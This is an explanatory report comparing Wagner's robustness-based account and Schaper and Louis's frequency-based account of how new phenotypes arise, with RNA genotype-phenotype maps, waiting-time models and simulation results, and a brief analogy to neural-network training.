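# Arrival of the fittest and arrival of the frequent: two accounts of how new phenotypes appear, and what they predict for gradient training

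## The two accounts and the concepts they share

In natural selection, heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common in a population. Selection can only act on variants that already exist. Random mutation only partly explains where these come from, because a random change in a gene does not produce an equally random change in the organism. Many mutations have no visible effect, and some traits appear repeatedly while others hardly ever do.

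Two accounts try to explain how new phenotypes appear. Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Zurich, developed the first in papers from 2005 onwards and in his 2014 book *Arrival of the Fittest*. Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis, theoretical physicists at Oxford, published the second in 2014 as *The arrival of the frequent*. Both start from the rule that turns genes into traits. Wagner asks how a population can keep a trait it depends on and still find new ones. Schaper and Louis ask which new traits appear first and which never appear.

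Both titles play on a remark that biologists usually credit to the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries. In the last sentence of *Species and Varieties, Their Origin by Mutation* (second edition 1906), he wrote that natural selection "may explain the survival of the fittest", but it "cannot explain the ...". He credited the line to a "Mr. Arthur Harris". J. Arthur Harris, also a botanist, had used it in a review of de Vries's theory in the April 1904 issue of *The Open Court*, but he too was quoting it, from memory and without a source. In *Whence “Arrival of the Fittest”?*, a note for the US National Center for Science Education, Glenn Branch traces the remark as far back as 1887, when the philosopher Jacob Gould Schurman made the same point in almost the same words.

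Sources differ on the date of de Vries's book because its copyright is from 1904, but the publisher's prospectus set publication for 1 February 1905, according to the Dutch notice *Boekbeoordeeling*. The book is based on lectures he gave at Berkeley in the summer of 1904. De Vries believed that new species arise in sudden leaps from an unchanged parent. Both modern accounts take up the gap he pointed to, but neither needs that belief.

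### Genotypes, phenotypes and RNA

A genotype is a heritable sequence, and a phenotype is the trait or structure it produces. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that assigns each genotype its phenotype. Nobody can write that rule down for a whole animal, but a computer can work it out for short RNA molecules.

RNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, G, C, U and A. Certain letters bind to each other, such as G to C and A to U, so the chain folds back on itself. The pattern of which positions pair with which is the molecule's secondary structure, and many RNA molecules need the right structure to work. In the RNA map, the sequence is the genotype and the lowest-energy secondary structure is the phenotype. A point mutation swaps one letter for one of the three others, so a sequence of 12 letters has 36 neighbours (sequences one mutation away).

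There are vastly more genotypes than phenotypes. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* reports that some 17 million sequences of 12 letters fold into just 57 structures, and about a trillion sequences of 20 letters fold into 11,218. The sequences are also distributed very unequally, with 95% of the 20-letter sequences folding into a tenth of the structures.

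### A map small enough to count

The remaining terms are easier to understand using a map small enough to fit in a table. A genotype here is a string of three digits, each 0 or 1, so there are eight genotypes, and each has three neighbours. Colours stand for phenotypes.

| Genotype | Phenotype | Its three neighbours | Robustness | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | grey | 001 grey, 010 green, 100 blue | 1/3 | 2 |
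| 001 | grey | 000 grey, 011 grey, 101 blue | 2/3 | 1 |
| 011 | grey | 001 grey, 111 grey, 010 green | 2/3 | 1 |
| 111 | grey | 011 grey, 101 blue, 110 red | 1/3 | 2 |
| 100 | blue | 101 blue, 000 grey, 110 red | 1/3 | 2 |
| 101 | blue | 100 blue, 001 grey, 111 grey | 1/3 | 1 |
| 010 | green | 000 grey, 011 grey, 110 red | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | red | 111 grey, 100 blue, 010 green | 0 | 3 |

*Phenotype frequency*, written F_p, is the fraction of all genotypes that produce phenotype p. Grey has a frequency of 4/8, blue 2/8, and green and red 1/8 each.

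A *neutral network* is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. The four grey genotypes form one, because changing one digit at a time leads from 000 to 001 to 011 to 111, all of which are grey. Wagner prefers the name "genotype network", since a mutation that doesn't change the phenotype can still have small effects on fitness. In real RNA, the sequences for one structure often form several networks that no single mutation connects. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) calls each of these networks a neutral component.

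*Robustness*, ρ, is the fraction of single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. Genotype 000 has one grey neighbour out of three, so its robustness is 1/3. A phenotype's robustness is the average over all its genotypes. The grey genotypes have twelve possible single mutations between them, and six of these leave the phenotype grey, so the robustness of grey is 1/2.

*Local frequency*, φ_pq, is the probability that one random mutation of a genotype with phenotype q produces phenotype p, averaged over all genotypes of q. Of the same twelve mutations from grey, three give blue, two give green and one gives red, so the local frequencies are 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12. Green and red are equally common on the map as a whole, yet grey genotypes mutate to green twice as often as to red. Global frequency is therefore only a rough guide to local frequency. In RNA, Schaper and Louis found fairly common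 structures that no single mutation could reach from a given starting network.

*Evolvability* has several meanings in biology. This report uses the one from *Robustness and evolvability* (Wagner 2008), which is the number of different new phenotypes one mutation away. This number is counted over a single genotype's own neighbours, or over the neighbours of the entire neutral network for a phenotype. In the table, no grey genotype has more than two new colours next to it, but grey as a whole has all three.

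The last two terms are defined for a population as well as a map. *Fixation* is the spread of a variant until every member of the population carries it. A fitter variant has good odds of fixing, and a neutral one can fix by chance alone, which biologists call neutral drift. *Discovery time*, T_p, is the median number of generations until phenotype p first appears. Suppose a grey population is spread evenly over its four genotypes and produces one mutant per generation, and, for simplicity, that any mutant that isn't grey dies. The chance that blue has appeared passes one half in the third generation, so its discovery time is three generations. The discovery time is four generations for green and eight for red.

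If the whole population is at 000 instead, red can't appear by a single mutation until the population has drifted along the network to 111.

### Wagner's account: a network with many neighbours

That last point is one of the main ideas in Wagner's account, and he reached it through a puzzle. Living things are highly robust. Proteins tolerate many changed amino acids, and bacteria survive the loss of many genes. Selection cannot act on a mutation that has no effect, so one would expect robustness to slow innovation.

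Wagner (2005), in *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality*, replied that mutations are neutral only in a particular context. The same mutation may matter a great deal if the environment or the rest of the sequence changes. One of his illustrations, which he owed to the biologist Walter Fontana, is an RNA molecule in which a change from C to G at one position leaves the structure unchanged. The mutation does alter which other positions can mutate harmlessly and what structure a second mutation elsewhere would produce.

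Three years later he separated two claims that the puzzle had run together. A robust *sequence* does have fewer new structures next to it, and here the brake is real. The toy map has the same trade-off along the grey network, where the two sturdier genotypes border one new colour each and the two more fragile ones border two. A robust *structure*, on the other hand, tends to have a much larger neutral network, and sequences in different parts of it have different neighbours. The second effect wins. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* offers a geometric picture of this, in which a network that spreads further through the space of genotypes has a larger surface, with more phenotypes touching it. (Eight genotypes are too few to reproduce the pattern. Red has no robustness at all and still borders every other colour.)

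In *The molecular origins of evolutionary innovations* (2011), Wagner argued that RNA, proteins, gene-regulation circuits and whole metabolisms share two features: genotypes with the same phenotype form connected networks that reach far across genotype space, and the neighbourhoods along each network contain different phenotypes. A population can therefore drift a long way without losing its phenotype, and different new phenotypes come within one mutation as it moves. If the genotypes for a phenotype were isolated from each other or confined to one small region, he argued, the population could reach only the few new phenotypes nearby. If every neighbourhood contained the same new phenotypes, drifting would not bring any others within reach.

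Wagner argues that such different systems share this layout because they are robust. A metabolism can be described as a string of 0s and 1s recording which of S known chemical reactions it can run. There are 2^S possible strings, and each has only S neighbours. If the strings with a given phenotype were scattered at random, two of them would almost never be neighbours, and there would be no network. Suppose instead that a fraction ν of every string's neighbours share its phenotype, and that a network is built outwards from one string by choosing those neighbours at random. At a distance of k changes from the start, each string adds on average ν(S − k) new ones that are one step further out. The network keeps growing outwards until that number falls below one, by which point it has crossed a fraction 1 − 1/(νS) of the space. With 5,000 reactions, even a ν of only 0.1 gives a fraction of 99.8%.

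Wagner stressed that real networks are not random, so this is only a reason to expect far-reaching networks. His computer explorations are consistent with that expectation, since two model metabolisms that can both live on glucose may differ in more than 70% of their reactions.

Wagner traces the idea of a space of sequences to John Maynard Smith, who wrote about a "protein space" in 1970. He traces the networks to modelling in the early 1990s, especially Peter Schuster and colleagues' work on RNA in 1994. His own contribution was to make the networks the centre of a theory of innovation.

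### The frequency account: what turns up first

Schaper and Louis start instead from the fact that some phenotypes have enormously more genotypes than others, and ask how this affects the order in which a population meets them. They calculate that a phenotype's discovery time is inversely proportional to its local frequency, which follows its global frequency loosely in RNA and closely in maps that assign phenotypes at random. A phenotype with a thousandth as many genotypes as another will therefore take roughly a thousand times as long to appear. For RNA of just 20 letters, they estimate that discovery times span about ten orders of magnitude.

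Selection cannot easily make up for a gap like that. Suppose conditions change so that two new phenotypes are fitter than the population's current one, and the rarer of the two is much fitter than the other. They can only compete if both are present, and the common one may arrive, spread and fix long before the rare one appears, even though a textbook view would expect the fittest to win. On the toy map, with the grey population spread out as before, blue appears before red three times in four, however fit red is. A blue population there could still reach red later, because 100 and 110 are neighbours, but in the RNA example that Schaper and Louis simulated, no single mutation led from the common structure to the better one.

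The environment may also change again before the rare phenotype appears, so that it misses the period when it would have been an advantage. Schaper and Louis concluded that most possible phenotypes may never appear, including some that would have been the fittest of all. They ended their paper by reversing de Vries's remark to say that the fittest may never arrive.

The arrival of the frequent differs from "survival of the flattest", an effect with a similar result. At high mutation rates, a population with a fragile phenotype keeps losing offspring to harmful mutations, and a less fit but more robust competitor can displace it. Both phenotypes already exist, and the competition between them is still selection in a broad sense. Theories that assume a population near equilibrium can describe it. The arrival of the frequent happens earlier, and far from equilibrium, because one of the phenotypes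 has not yet appeared.

This account also has forerunners. Schuster's group had noted that evolution might favour RNA structures with large networks, and in 2008 Matthew Cowperthwaite and colleagues described an "ascent of the abundant". Schaper and Louis added the population genetics, which let them predict how long each phenotype would take to appear.

### A claim about the source and a claim about the target

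The two accounts largely agree on the facts. Srivastava and colleagues list properties that recur across many genotype-phenotype maps, including far more genotypes than phenotypes, a very skewed distribution of phenotype frequencies, and high robustness. Wagner reported the skew in RNA years before Schaper and Louis built on it. Schaper and Louis also cite his work on how drift widens the range of phenotypes a population can find. Their model needs that drift because a population on a single genotype has only a few phenotypes within one mutation.

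The two accounts differ in whether they focus on the phenotype the population has now (the source of a mutation) or the one that has yet to appear (the target). Wagner's central claim is that the more robust the current phenotype is, the more kinds of new phenotype the population can reach by mutation. The frequency account claims that the more genotypes a new phenotype has, the sooner it appears, more or less regardless of where the population began.

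Evolvability is the number of different phenotypes that mutations can produce, so a phenotype produced by one mutation in a million adds as much to it as a phenotype produced by one in three. Local frequency measures how often mutations produce each phenotype. On the toy map, three of grey's six mutations produce blue, two produce green and one produces red. Grey's evolvability is therefore three, but that number alone isn't enough to predict which colour is most likely.

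*A tractable genotype–phenotype map* contains a related complaint, that Wagner's argument concerns the static structure of the space and leaves out evolutionary dynamics. This is a little unfair, because he also simulated evolving populations. But he counted how many different structures lay next to the population and did not record which of them it produced first, so the complaint is still correct about the order in which structures appear.

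One could test the difference in principle by varying the robustness of the starting phenotype while holding the target fixed, then varying how common the target is while holding the start fixed, and seeing whether the wait for the target changes. Wagner did something close to both in 2008, using random walks through RNA sequences to search for a structure chosen in advance. Neither the robustness nor the frequency of the starting structure had much effect on how long the search took, while rarer targets took somewhat longer to find. Wagner attributed the weak effect of the starting point to the many other structures a walk passes through on its way to the target. On this one question, his own data support the frequency account, but his walks could change phenotype at every step, so they don't model a population that selection holds to a neutral network.

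The two accounts are easy to confuse because frequent phenotypes are usually robust. In a simplified model of RNA, a structure fixes the letters at some positions and leaves k of the L positions free. Then 4^k sequences fold into it, a fraction 4^(k−L) of the total, and k/L of all mutations leave the structure unchanged. Frequency therefore rises exponentially with k, while robustness rises only linearly. With 12 positions, going from six free ones to eight makes the structure 16 times as common but raises its robustness only from 1/2 to 2/3. Real folding is more complicated, but Srivastava and colleagues report the same relation across many genotype-phenotype maps, with robustness growing as the logarithm of frequency.

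A large neutral network helps in both accounts, but for different reasons. In Wagner's account, a population that already occupies a large network can reach more new phenotypes from it. In Schaper and Louis's, a population is more likely to find a network it hasn't yet reached if that network is large. If biologists find that the molecules in living cells have unusually large networks, a follower of Wagner can take this as a sign that robust phenotypes are good places to innovate from, while a follower of Louis can answer that those were simply the molecules that arrived. The observation alone can't decide between the two accounts, and their definitions allow both to be true at once.

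Machine learning raises a similar question. Training changes a neural network's weights in small steps, and very many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Unlike in mutation, an error signal determines the direction of these steps. Does training first reach the behaviours that the most settings produce, or does it matter more which behaviours lie next to the one the network already has?

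## Mathematical models of the wait for a new phenotype

Biologists argued for years, mostly informally, about whether robustness speeds up or slows down innovation. The number of generations a population needs to produce one particular phenotype depends on Wagner's evolvability, but also on the population's size, its mutation rate and how widely its members spread over the network. Two models, published four years apart, calculate this wait. All new phenotypes are equally likely in the first model, while in the second they differ in frequency, and robustness still appears in the result.

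### Robustness when every target is equally likely

In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010), Draghi, Parsons and colleagues reduced the genotype-phenotype map to three numbers. Robustness, ρ (q in the paper), is the same for every genotype. P is the number of alternative phenotypes in the whole map, and K is the number of these that a single genotype can reach by one mutation. Each genotype's K phenotypes are drawn at random from the P.

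The population has N members, and each offspring mutates with probability μ. A neutral mutation moves the offspring to a new genotype, with a new draw of K phenotypes that further mutations can reach. Any other mutation produces one of the K phenotypes the parent could reach. These phenotypes are all lethal at first, so the population stays on its neutral network. Then the environment changes, one of the P phenotypes becomes the fittest, and the model gives the average number of generations until a mutant with that phenotype appears.

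The simplest case is K = P, where every genotype can mutate to every phenotype. Draghi and colleagues used a population of N = 10,000, a mutation rate of μ = 0.001 and P = 100 phenotypes. This gives ten mutants per generation, each with a chance of (1 − ρ)/100 of hitting the target. The average wait is therefore about 10/(1 − ρ) generations, which is 10 with no robustness, 20 when ρ is 0.5 and 100 when ρ is 0.9. Because every phenotype is already one mutation away, neutral mutations can't bring new ones within reach. They only reduce the number of mutations that could hit the target, so any increase in robustness slows adaptation.

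They then cut K to 30 and to 5. With K = 5, only one genotype in twenty borders the target, but a non-neutral mutation of such a genotype hits it one time in five. The chance per mutation, averaged over all genotypes, is therefore still (1 − ρ)/100. A smaller K makes that chance vary more between genotypes. Most genotypes can't produce the target at all, and the population may not contain any that can.

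Robustness helps here, up to a point. If ρ is very low, nearly every mutant dies and the population stays almost uniform, so it may wait a long time for a member that borders the target. At ρ = 0 it could never leave its genotype, so it would never reach the target unless that genotype already bordered it. A somewhat more robust population builds up many neutral variants, each with its own K/P chance of bordering the target. If ρ is very high, there are plenty of such variants, but hardly any of their mutations change the phenotype.

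New individuals that border the target appear at a rate of about NμρK/P per generation, which rises with robustness, ρ. Each then produces the target at a rate of μ(1 − ρ)/K, which falls as robustness rises. The wait is therefore shortest at an intermediate robustness, which is higher when K/P is smaller.

Larger populations and higher mutation rates bring back the simple pattern in which robustness only slows adaptation. A large, fast-mutating population probably already has members that border the target, so it gains less from accumulating more of them. Draghi and colleagues also measured something closer to Wagner's evolvability, the number of different phenotypes that mutation produces in each generation. This number can also peak at an intermediate robustness when K is below P, but here larger populations and higher mutation rates increase the benefit of robustness instead of removing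 it.

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, but the result does not depend on them. The intermediate optimum remained when a neutral mutation replaced only some of the K phenotypes, when K varied with robustness, and when the alternatives were harmful but not lethal. The condition that K is smaller than P is also realistic for RNA. For sequences of 40 letters, the estimated K was about 19 and the estimated P was above 60,000. Simulated RNA populations also had an intermediate optimum.

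An intermediate level of robustness can still be very high. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz, 2023) models organisms in which the same genes control several cell types, so a mutation that improves one trait tends to spoil others. Populations in this model adapted best at a robustness of about 0.99, compared with about 0.5 in a model like Draghi's.

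The model supports Wagner's claim that robustness can speed up innovation, and gives the conditions under which this happens. Its main limitation for comparing the two accounts is that it draws each genotype's K phenotypes at random from all P, with each equally likely. No phenotype is more frequent than another, so the model can't be used to compare the effect of robustness with the effect of frequency.

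### Discovery time in a diverse population

Schaper and Louis restore those differences in their model. N individuals each carry a genotype of L letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ during reproduction. When Lμ is well below one, few offspring have two mutations, and a generation contains about NLμ mutants.

Suppose everyone has phenotype q, which now stands for a phenotype and has nothing to do with Draghi's robustness. The expected number of individuals with the new phenotype p in each generation is then the number of mutants multiplied by the local frequency:

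m = N L μ φ_pq

If they appear independently of each other, the chance of seeing none in one generation is e^(−m), and the chance of seeing none in T generations is e^(−mT). The discovery time is the median wait, so this last chance has to equal one half, which gives

T_p = ln 2 / (N L μ φ_pq)

For the toy map from earlier, with one mutant per generation and local frequencies of 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12, the formula gives 2.8 generations for blue, 4.2 for green and 8.3 for red. These are close to the three, four and eight found by counting in whole generations.

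The derivation treats φ_pq, an average over every genotype of q, as if it applied to the population at every moment. This mean-field approximation is reasonable if the population is polymorphic, meaning spread over many different genotypes, which happens when NLμ is much larger than one.

### Discovery time when everyone has the same genotype

If NLμ is much smaller than one, mutants are rare and usually die out before the next one appears. The population is then monomorphic, meaning nearly all individuals have the same genotype at any given time. It can only produce the phenotypes one mutation away from that genotype, however many individuals it has.

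The population has to drift to reach other phenotypes. It produces NLμρ neutral mutants per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population. The population therefore moves to a new genotype Lμρ times per generation on average, or once every 1/(Lμρ) generations. The population size cancels because a larger population produces more neutral mutants, but each is less likely to spread.

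If the genetic alphabet has K letters (four for RNA), a genotype of length L has (K − 1)L neighbours, and the population produces any particular one about once every (K − 1)/(Nμ) generations. Dividing the time between moves by this interval gives N/((K − 1)Lρ), the average number of times the population produces each neighbour before it moves on. When the population size N is much larger than the genome length L, this number is high, so each neighbour of the current genotype will almost certainly appear.

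The wait for a rare phenotype then depends on how soon the population drifts to a genotype that borders it. An average genotype of q has (K − 1)Lφ_pq mutations that lead to p. When this number is well below one, it is also roughly the chance that the next genotype borders p. Multiplying by the rate of moves gives the rate at which p comes within reach, and hence

T_p = ln 2 / (L²(K − 1) μ ρ φ_pq)

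Schaper and Louis point out that this formula differs from the first only in having L(K − 1)ρ in place of N. For sequences of 12 letters with a robustness of one half, L(K − 1)ρ is 18, so a thousand identical individuals find rare phenotypes no faster than 18 individuals that each explore independently.

Populations that are small compared with the length of the genome are an exception. They drift to a new genotype before they have produced most of the neighbours of the old one, so which neighbours appear is a matter of chance, as in a diverse population, and the first formula applies again.

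Many populations fall between the two extremes, and Schaper and Louis have no exact formula for them. Instead, they multiply N in the first formula by a correction factor, γ, which they fit to simulations. This factor is close to 1 in a very diverse population and falls towards L(K − 1)ρ/N in a large population with one genotype at a time.

### The test on a random map

To check the formulas, they built a map with 12 positions and four letters, which has about 16.8 million genotypes, and assigned these at random to 58 phenotypes whose frequencies spanned about five orders of magnitude. The starting phenotype had half of all genotypes, because on such a map a phenotype needs more than about 37% of them to form one connected network. They made every other phenotype lethal, so the population of 1,000 kept the starting phenotype while the simulation recorded when each of the 57 alternatives first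 appeared. They repeated this 100 times, and some runs lasted up to 70 billion generations.

At a mutation rate of 0.01 per letter, a generation has about 120 mutants, and the first formula predicted the waits for the rarer phenotypes well. The more common ones appeared in the first generation or two. At a rate of one in a million, there is about one mutant every 80 generations, and the second formula worked for rare phenotypes but failed for those with a local frequency above about 1/36. Each genotype has 36 neighbours, so a phenotype that common is next to almost any genotype, and the population doesn't need to drift to find it. At a rate of one in ten thousand, neither formula worked by itself. A single γ of 0.099 corrected the first formula for all the phenotypes, as though only 99 of the 1,000 individuals were exploring independently.

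In all three cases, the rarer phenotypes took longer to appear, in proportion to their rarity. This was an easy test because the mean-field approximation assumes that one genotype's neighbours are statistically much like another's, which is roughly true on a random map. In real RNA, similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours, so a population has to drift further to find something new, and Schaper and Louis needed a stronger correction for RNA.

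### Robustness and frequency in one formula

The formula for a monomorphic population contains a quantity from each account, the robustness of the source (ρ) and the local frequency of the target (φ_pq). It seems to imply that more robustness always shortens the wait.

But the two quantities are linked. If a fraction ρ of mutations are neutral, all the new phenotypes together can only account for the remaining 1 − ρ. Let w be the share of these non-neutral mutations that produce p, so that φ_pq = (1 − ρ)w. With everything else held constant, the discovery time then varies as

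1 / (ρ(1 − ρ)w)

Schaper and Louis don't take this step, which simplifies by treating w as fixed while ρ changes, but it allows a direct comparison of the two effects. The wait is shortest when ρ is one half, because the product ρ(1 − ρ) is largest there. A less robust population drifts too slowly, and a more robust one produces too few new phenotypes as it drifts. In a diverse population, drift no longer limits the search, so the wait varies as 1/((1 − ρ)w) and increases with robustness.

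| Robustness of the current phenotype | Wait with one genotype at a time (shortest = 1) | Wait in a diverse population (no robustness = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 100 |

The wait in a monomorphic population changes by less than a factor of three as robustness ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The share w varies far more, by several orders of magnitude on the random map. Which of two reachable phenotypes appears first depends almost entirely on w. Robustness has no effect on the order because both phenotypes are reached from the same starting point.

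In this formula, Wagner's evolvability is the number of phenotypes for which w is greater than zero. Since the shares must add up to one, the average share is one divided by the evolvability. If a starting phenotype has twice as many kinds of neighbour, each therefore has, on average, half the share of the non-neutral mutations. This doesn't contradict Wagner, whose claim was about the range of phenotypes within reach. A phenotype with a w of zero can't be reached by a single mutation, whatever the value of ρ, but it becomes reachable if a move to a different neutral network raises w above zero.

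The simplification fails when changing the starting phenotype alters w as well as ρ, as it usually will in a real map. The formula also assumes that the population can drift over the whole network, which is often untrue at low robustness because the network breaks into disconnected pieces. It doesn't apply to targets so common that nearly every genotype borders them.

It also fails when neutral changes have no effect on what later mutations can do. *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?* (Farheen, Boroda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. It simulates networks of 5 to 1,000 logic gates, where the genotype is the wiring and the phenotype is the function the network computes. Each network began with the function NAND, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1, and had to evolve the opposite function, AND. The chance that a mutation helps is the share of connections that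 can affect the output, multiplied by the share of changes to those connections that improve it. This product has nearly the same form as (1 − ρ)w.

The number of mutations needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the network when most of the gates were idle, but hardly changed with size when every connection in the starting network affected the output. The idle gates did not make the wait longer in time, because a larger network also has more connections that can mutate. The formula for a diverse population also predicts that idle letters do not lengthen the wait, since adding them raises L and ρ together and leaves L(1 − ρ) unchanged.

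Changes to idle letters don't alter which useful mutations are available, so drift through these changes can't help in the way Wagner described. The formula for a monomorphic population is wrong in this case because it implies that idle letters shorten the wait by letting the population drift faster.

### A race between two fitter phenotypes

The models so far have only one target. Schaper and Louis simulated a race between two fitter phenotypes, using the map for 12-letter RNA. The common target has a local frequency of 0.067 and the rare one 0.0015, a ratio of about 45.

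A population of 1,000 individuals with a mutation rate of 0.001 per letter produces 12 mutants per generation. On average, 0.8 mutants per generation have the common phenotype and 0.018 have the rare one. Without the correction γ, the first formula gives discovery times of about 0.9 generations for the common phenotype and 38.5 for the rare one. On average, the population produces about 45 common mutants before the first rare one appears.

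A new mutant usually dies out by chance, even if it is fitter than everyone else, so what matters is how often a phenotype appears and then goes on to spread. When mutations are rare enough that each spreads or dies out before the next one matters, this rate is the arrival rate multiplied by the probability of fixation. Biologists call models of this kind origin-fixation models. Reinforcement learning has a similar two-step form, since it can only reward behaviour that a system has already tried.

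A mutant with a selective advantage s leaves on average 1 + s times as many offspring as its competitors. If s is small, but not so small that chance outweighs it, its probability of fixation is about 2s. The odds that the common phenotype wins the race are then

(φ_common / φ_rare) × (s_common / s_rare)

The first ratio is 45, so the rare phenotype needs about 45 times the selective advantage of the common one to have an even chance. Schaper and Louis gave the common phenotype an advantage of 0.2%, so the rare one would need about 9%. This calculation assumes weak mutation and doesn't describe the population with 12 mutants per generation. Lowering the mutation rate makes both phenotypes arrive less often, but the ratio of their average arrival rates stays at 45.

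The argument predates both models of the wait and comes from *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (Yampolsky and Stoltzfus, 2001). The standard view then was that mutation could not steer evolution against selection because mutation rates are so much smaller than selective advantages. Yampolsky and Stoltzfus replied that this is true only if the variants are already in the population. If they still have to appear, a variant that mutation produces more often has a head start, even when mutation rates are very low.

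*Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018), a later account of the model, gave one variant twice the advantage of the other and made the less fit variant up to 1,000 times as likely to arise by mutation. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the ratio of the less fit variant's fixations to the fitter variant's was close to the mutation ratio divided by two, as the origin-fixation formula predicts. Making selection as much as 200 times stronger did not change this. Stronger selection raises both variants' chances of fixation, so the odds between them stay roughly the same.

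But when both variants were present from the start, even at only 0.5% of the population each, the mutation ratio had practically no effect and the fitter variant nearly always won. Stoltzfus compares the two situations to restaurants. At a buffet, a customer who prefers cherry pie takes it even if there are five apple pies for every cherry one. At a sushi conveyor belt, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon, because salmon comes past more often and the two dishes are rarely side by side.

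Real populations lie somewhere between these two cases. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews simulations of protein adaptation that measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the changes that became fixed followed the mutation rates. The score was about 1 when the population size times the mutation rate was around 0.0001. It eventually fell to 0 as this product increased, with most of the fall occurring as the product rose from 0.01 to 1. Frequency therefore has its strongest effect on which phenotype becomes fixed when new mutations are scarce.

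### Why extra fitness may not save the rare phenotype

The figure of 45 depends on the assumption that mutants of each phenotype arrive independently, at a steady average rate. That assumption fails in a monomorphic population, which produces no mutants with the target phenotype until it drifts to a genotype that borders the target. The same mutant can then appear repeatedly.

Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, worked out what these bursts do to a race. The average size of a burst, M, is about N/((K − 1)Lρ), the same ratio that measures how thoroughly a population tries its neighbours before it drifts away. If each mutant has a probability π of fixing, the chance that one of them fixes before the burst ends is approximately

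1 / (1 + 1/(πM))

In the simulations with 1,000 individuals and 12-letter sequences, M was about 78. A phenotype with a 0.2% advantage then has roughly a 24% chance of taking over during a burst, while one with a 10% advantage has about a 93% chance. Making the advantage 50 times larger therefore raises the chance per burst only about fourfold. Once a phenotype is fit enough to take over during its first burst, more fitness helps little, because the main delay is the wait for that burst.

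A rare phenotype therefore can't make up for its rarity as easily as the origin-fixation formula suggests, and it may still lose to a more frequent one even with a selective advantage 45 times as large. When Martin and colleagues ran a two-target race on the RNA map, extra fitness raised the rare phenotype's chance of winning, but by much less than the average-rate model predicted.

This strengthens the frequency account, but only for certain populations. Bursts occur only in a population that is large compared with the length of the sequence but has less than about one new mutation in that sequence per generation. Martin and colleagues cite estimates that put vertebrate genes of up to 1,000 letters in this range. Most microbes have populations that are too large and too diverse. RNA viruses also mutate very fast, so the steady average rates describe them better.

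### Survival of the flattest

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, use two strains to show how survival of the flattest works. One in ten mutations is harmless in strain A and one in five is harmless in strain B. All other mutations are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's survive, so B grows about 10% faster even though individuals of both strains reproduce at the same speed.

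In general, a strain's growth rate is σQ, where σ is the speed at which its members reproduce and Q is the fraction of their offspring that survive mutation. Suppose A reproduces 1.5 times as fast as B. At low mutation rates, A easily outgrows B. With the numbers above, B overtakes A when more than about 91% of offspring carry a mutation. B's fitness peak is lower than A's but flatter, so a mutation does less damage.

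*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) found the same reversal in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors. In each of 12 pairs of competing strains, one strain copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the other, but the slower strain won once the mutation rate was high enough.

As Wilke and Adami note, the σQ theory only covers two strains that both start in substantial numbers, so it can't describe competition with a phenotype that has yet to appear. Survival of the flattest also requires a high mutation rate, while the arrival of the frequent is strongest when mutations are rare.

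Both effects can occur in the same system. In Schaper and Louis's race, the rare phenotype is also the less robust of the two. As they raised the mutation rate, the rare phenotype appeared more often but lost more of its offspring to harmful mutations. At the highest rates, these losses made it harder for the rare phenotype to take over when its fitness advantage was modest.

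## Computer enumeration and simulated evolution

The formulas for the waiting time require values for robustness and local frequency, which researchers have to measure in a real map. For short RNA molecules, a computer can predict the structure of every possible sequence and count the mutations that lead from each structure to every other. For longer molecules, it can do this only for a sample of sequences. Several groups have built maps in these ways and then simulated populations evolving on them.

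### The variety around a robust structure

Wagner's 2008 claim that robust structures are more evolvable was based on RNA sequences of 30 letters. There are about 10^18 such sequences, far too many to fold, so he sampled a million at random. The most common structure appeared about 1,600 times in the sample, while others appeared only once. He then took 75,000 structures, used a program to find a sequence that folds into each one, and folded all 90 neighbours of each sequence.

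He compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. A sequence's robustness and the number of different new structures one mutation away had a correlation of −0.64, mostly because a sequence that keeps its structure under 60 of its 90 mutations has only 30 left that could produce something new. Among the mutations that changed the structure, the share that led to structures different from one another was almost uncorrelated with robustness (−0.06).

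The sign reversed when Wagner compared whole structures. He took the 25,000 most common structures, found 100 sequences for each, and obtained a correlation of +0.55 between a structure's robustness and his estimate of its evolvability. Two other measurements fit his explanation that robust structures have larger networks with more varied neighbours. Frequency and robustness had a correlation of 0.64, and the neighbourhoods of different sequences mostly differed. Pooling the 100 neighbourhoods and removing duplicates left a median of 60% of the structures he had counted separately. This figure would have been 1% if the neighbourhoods had all contained the same structures and 100% if they had not overlapped.

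The figure of +0.55 is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the rarest structures in the sample may have around a trillion sequences each, so Wagner couldn't count everything next to a whole network. He counted the different structures next to his 100 sequences and multiplied that number by the structure's frequency. But frequency alone already correlates with robustness at 0.64, so a product that contains frequency will tend to correlate with robustness too. Including the count actually lowered the correlation. The method also treats a network ten times as large as having ten times as many new neighbours, although many of them must be repeats. (Wagner claimed only that evolvability rises with his estimate, not that it rises in proportion.)

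Complete enumeration supports his conclusion without relying on the estimate. In *The Ascent of the Abundant*, Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008) folded every RNA sequence of 12 to 18 letters and found 59 structures at the shortest length and 3,211 at the longest. More frequent structures tended to have more other structures one mutation away from their sequences, with a correlation of 0.88 for 12 letters and 0.91 for 18. Since more frequent structures also tend to be more robust, robust structures tend to border more kinds of structure.

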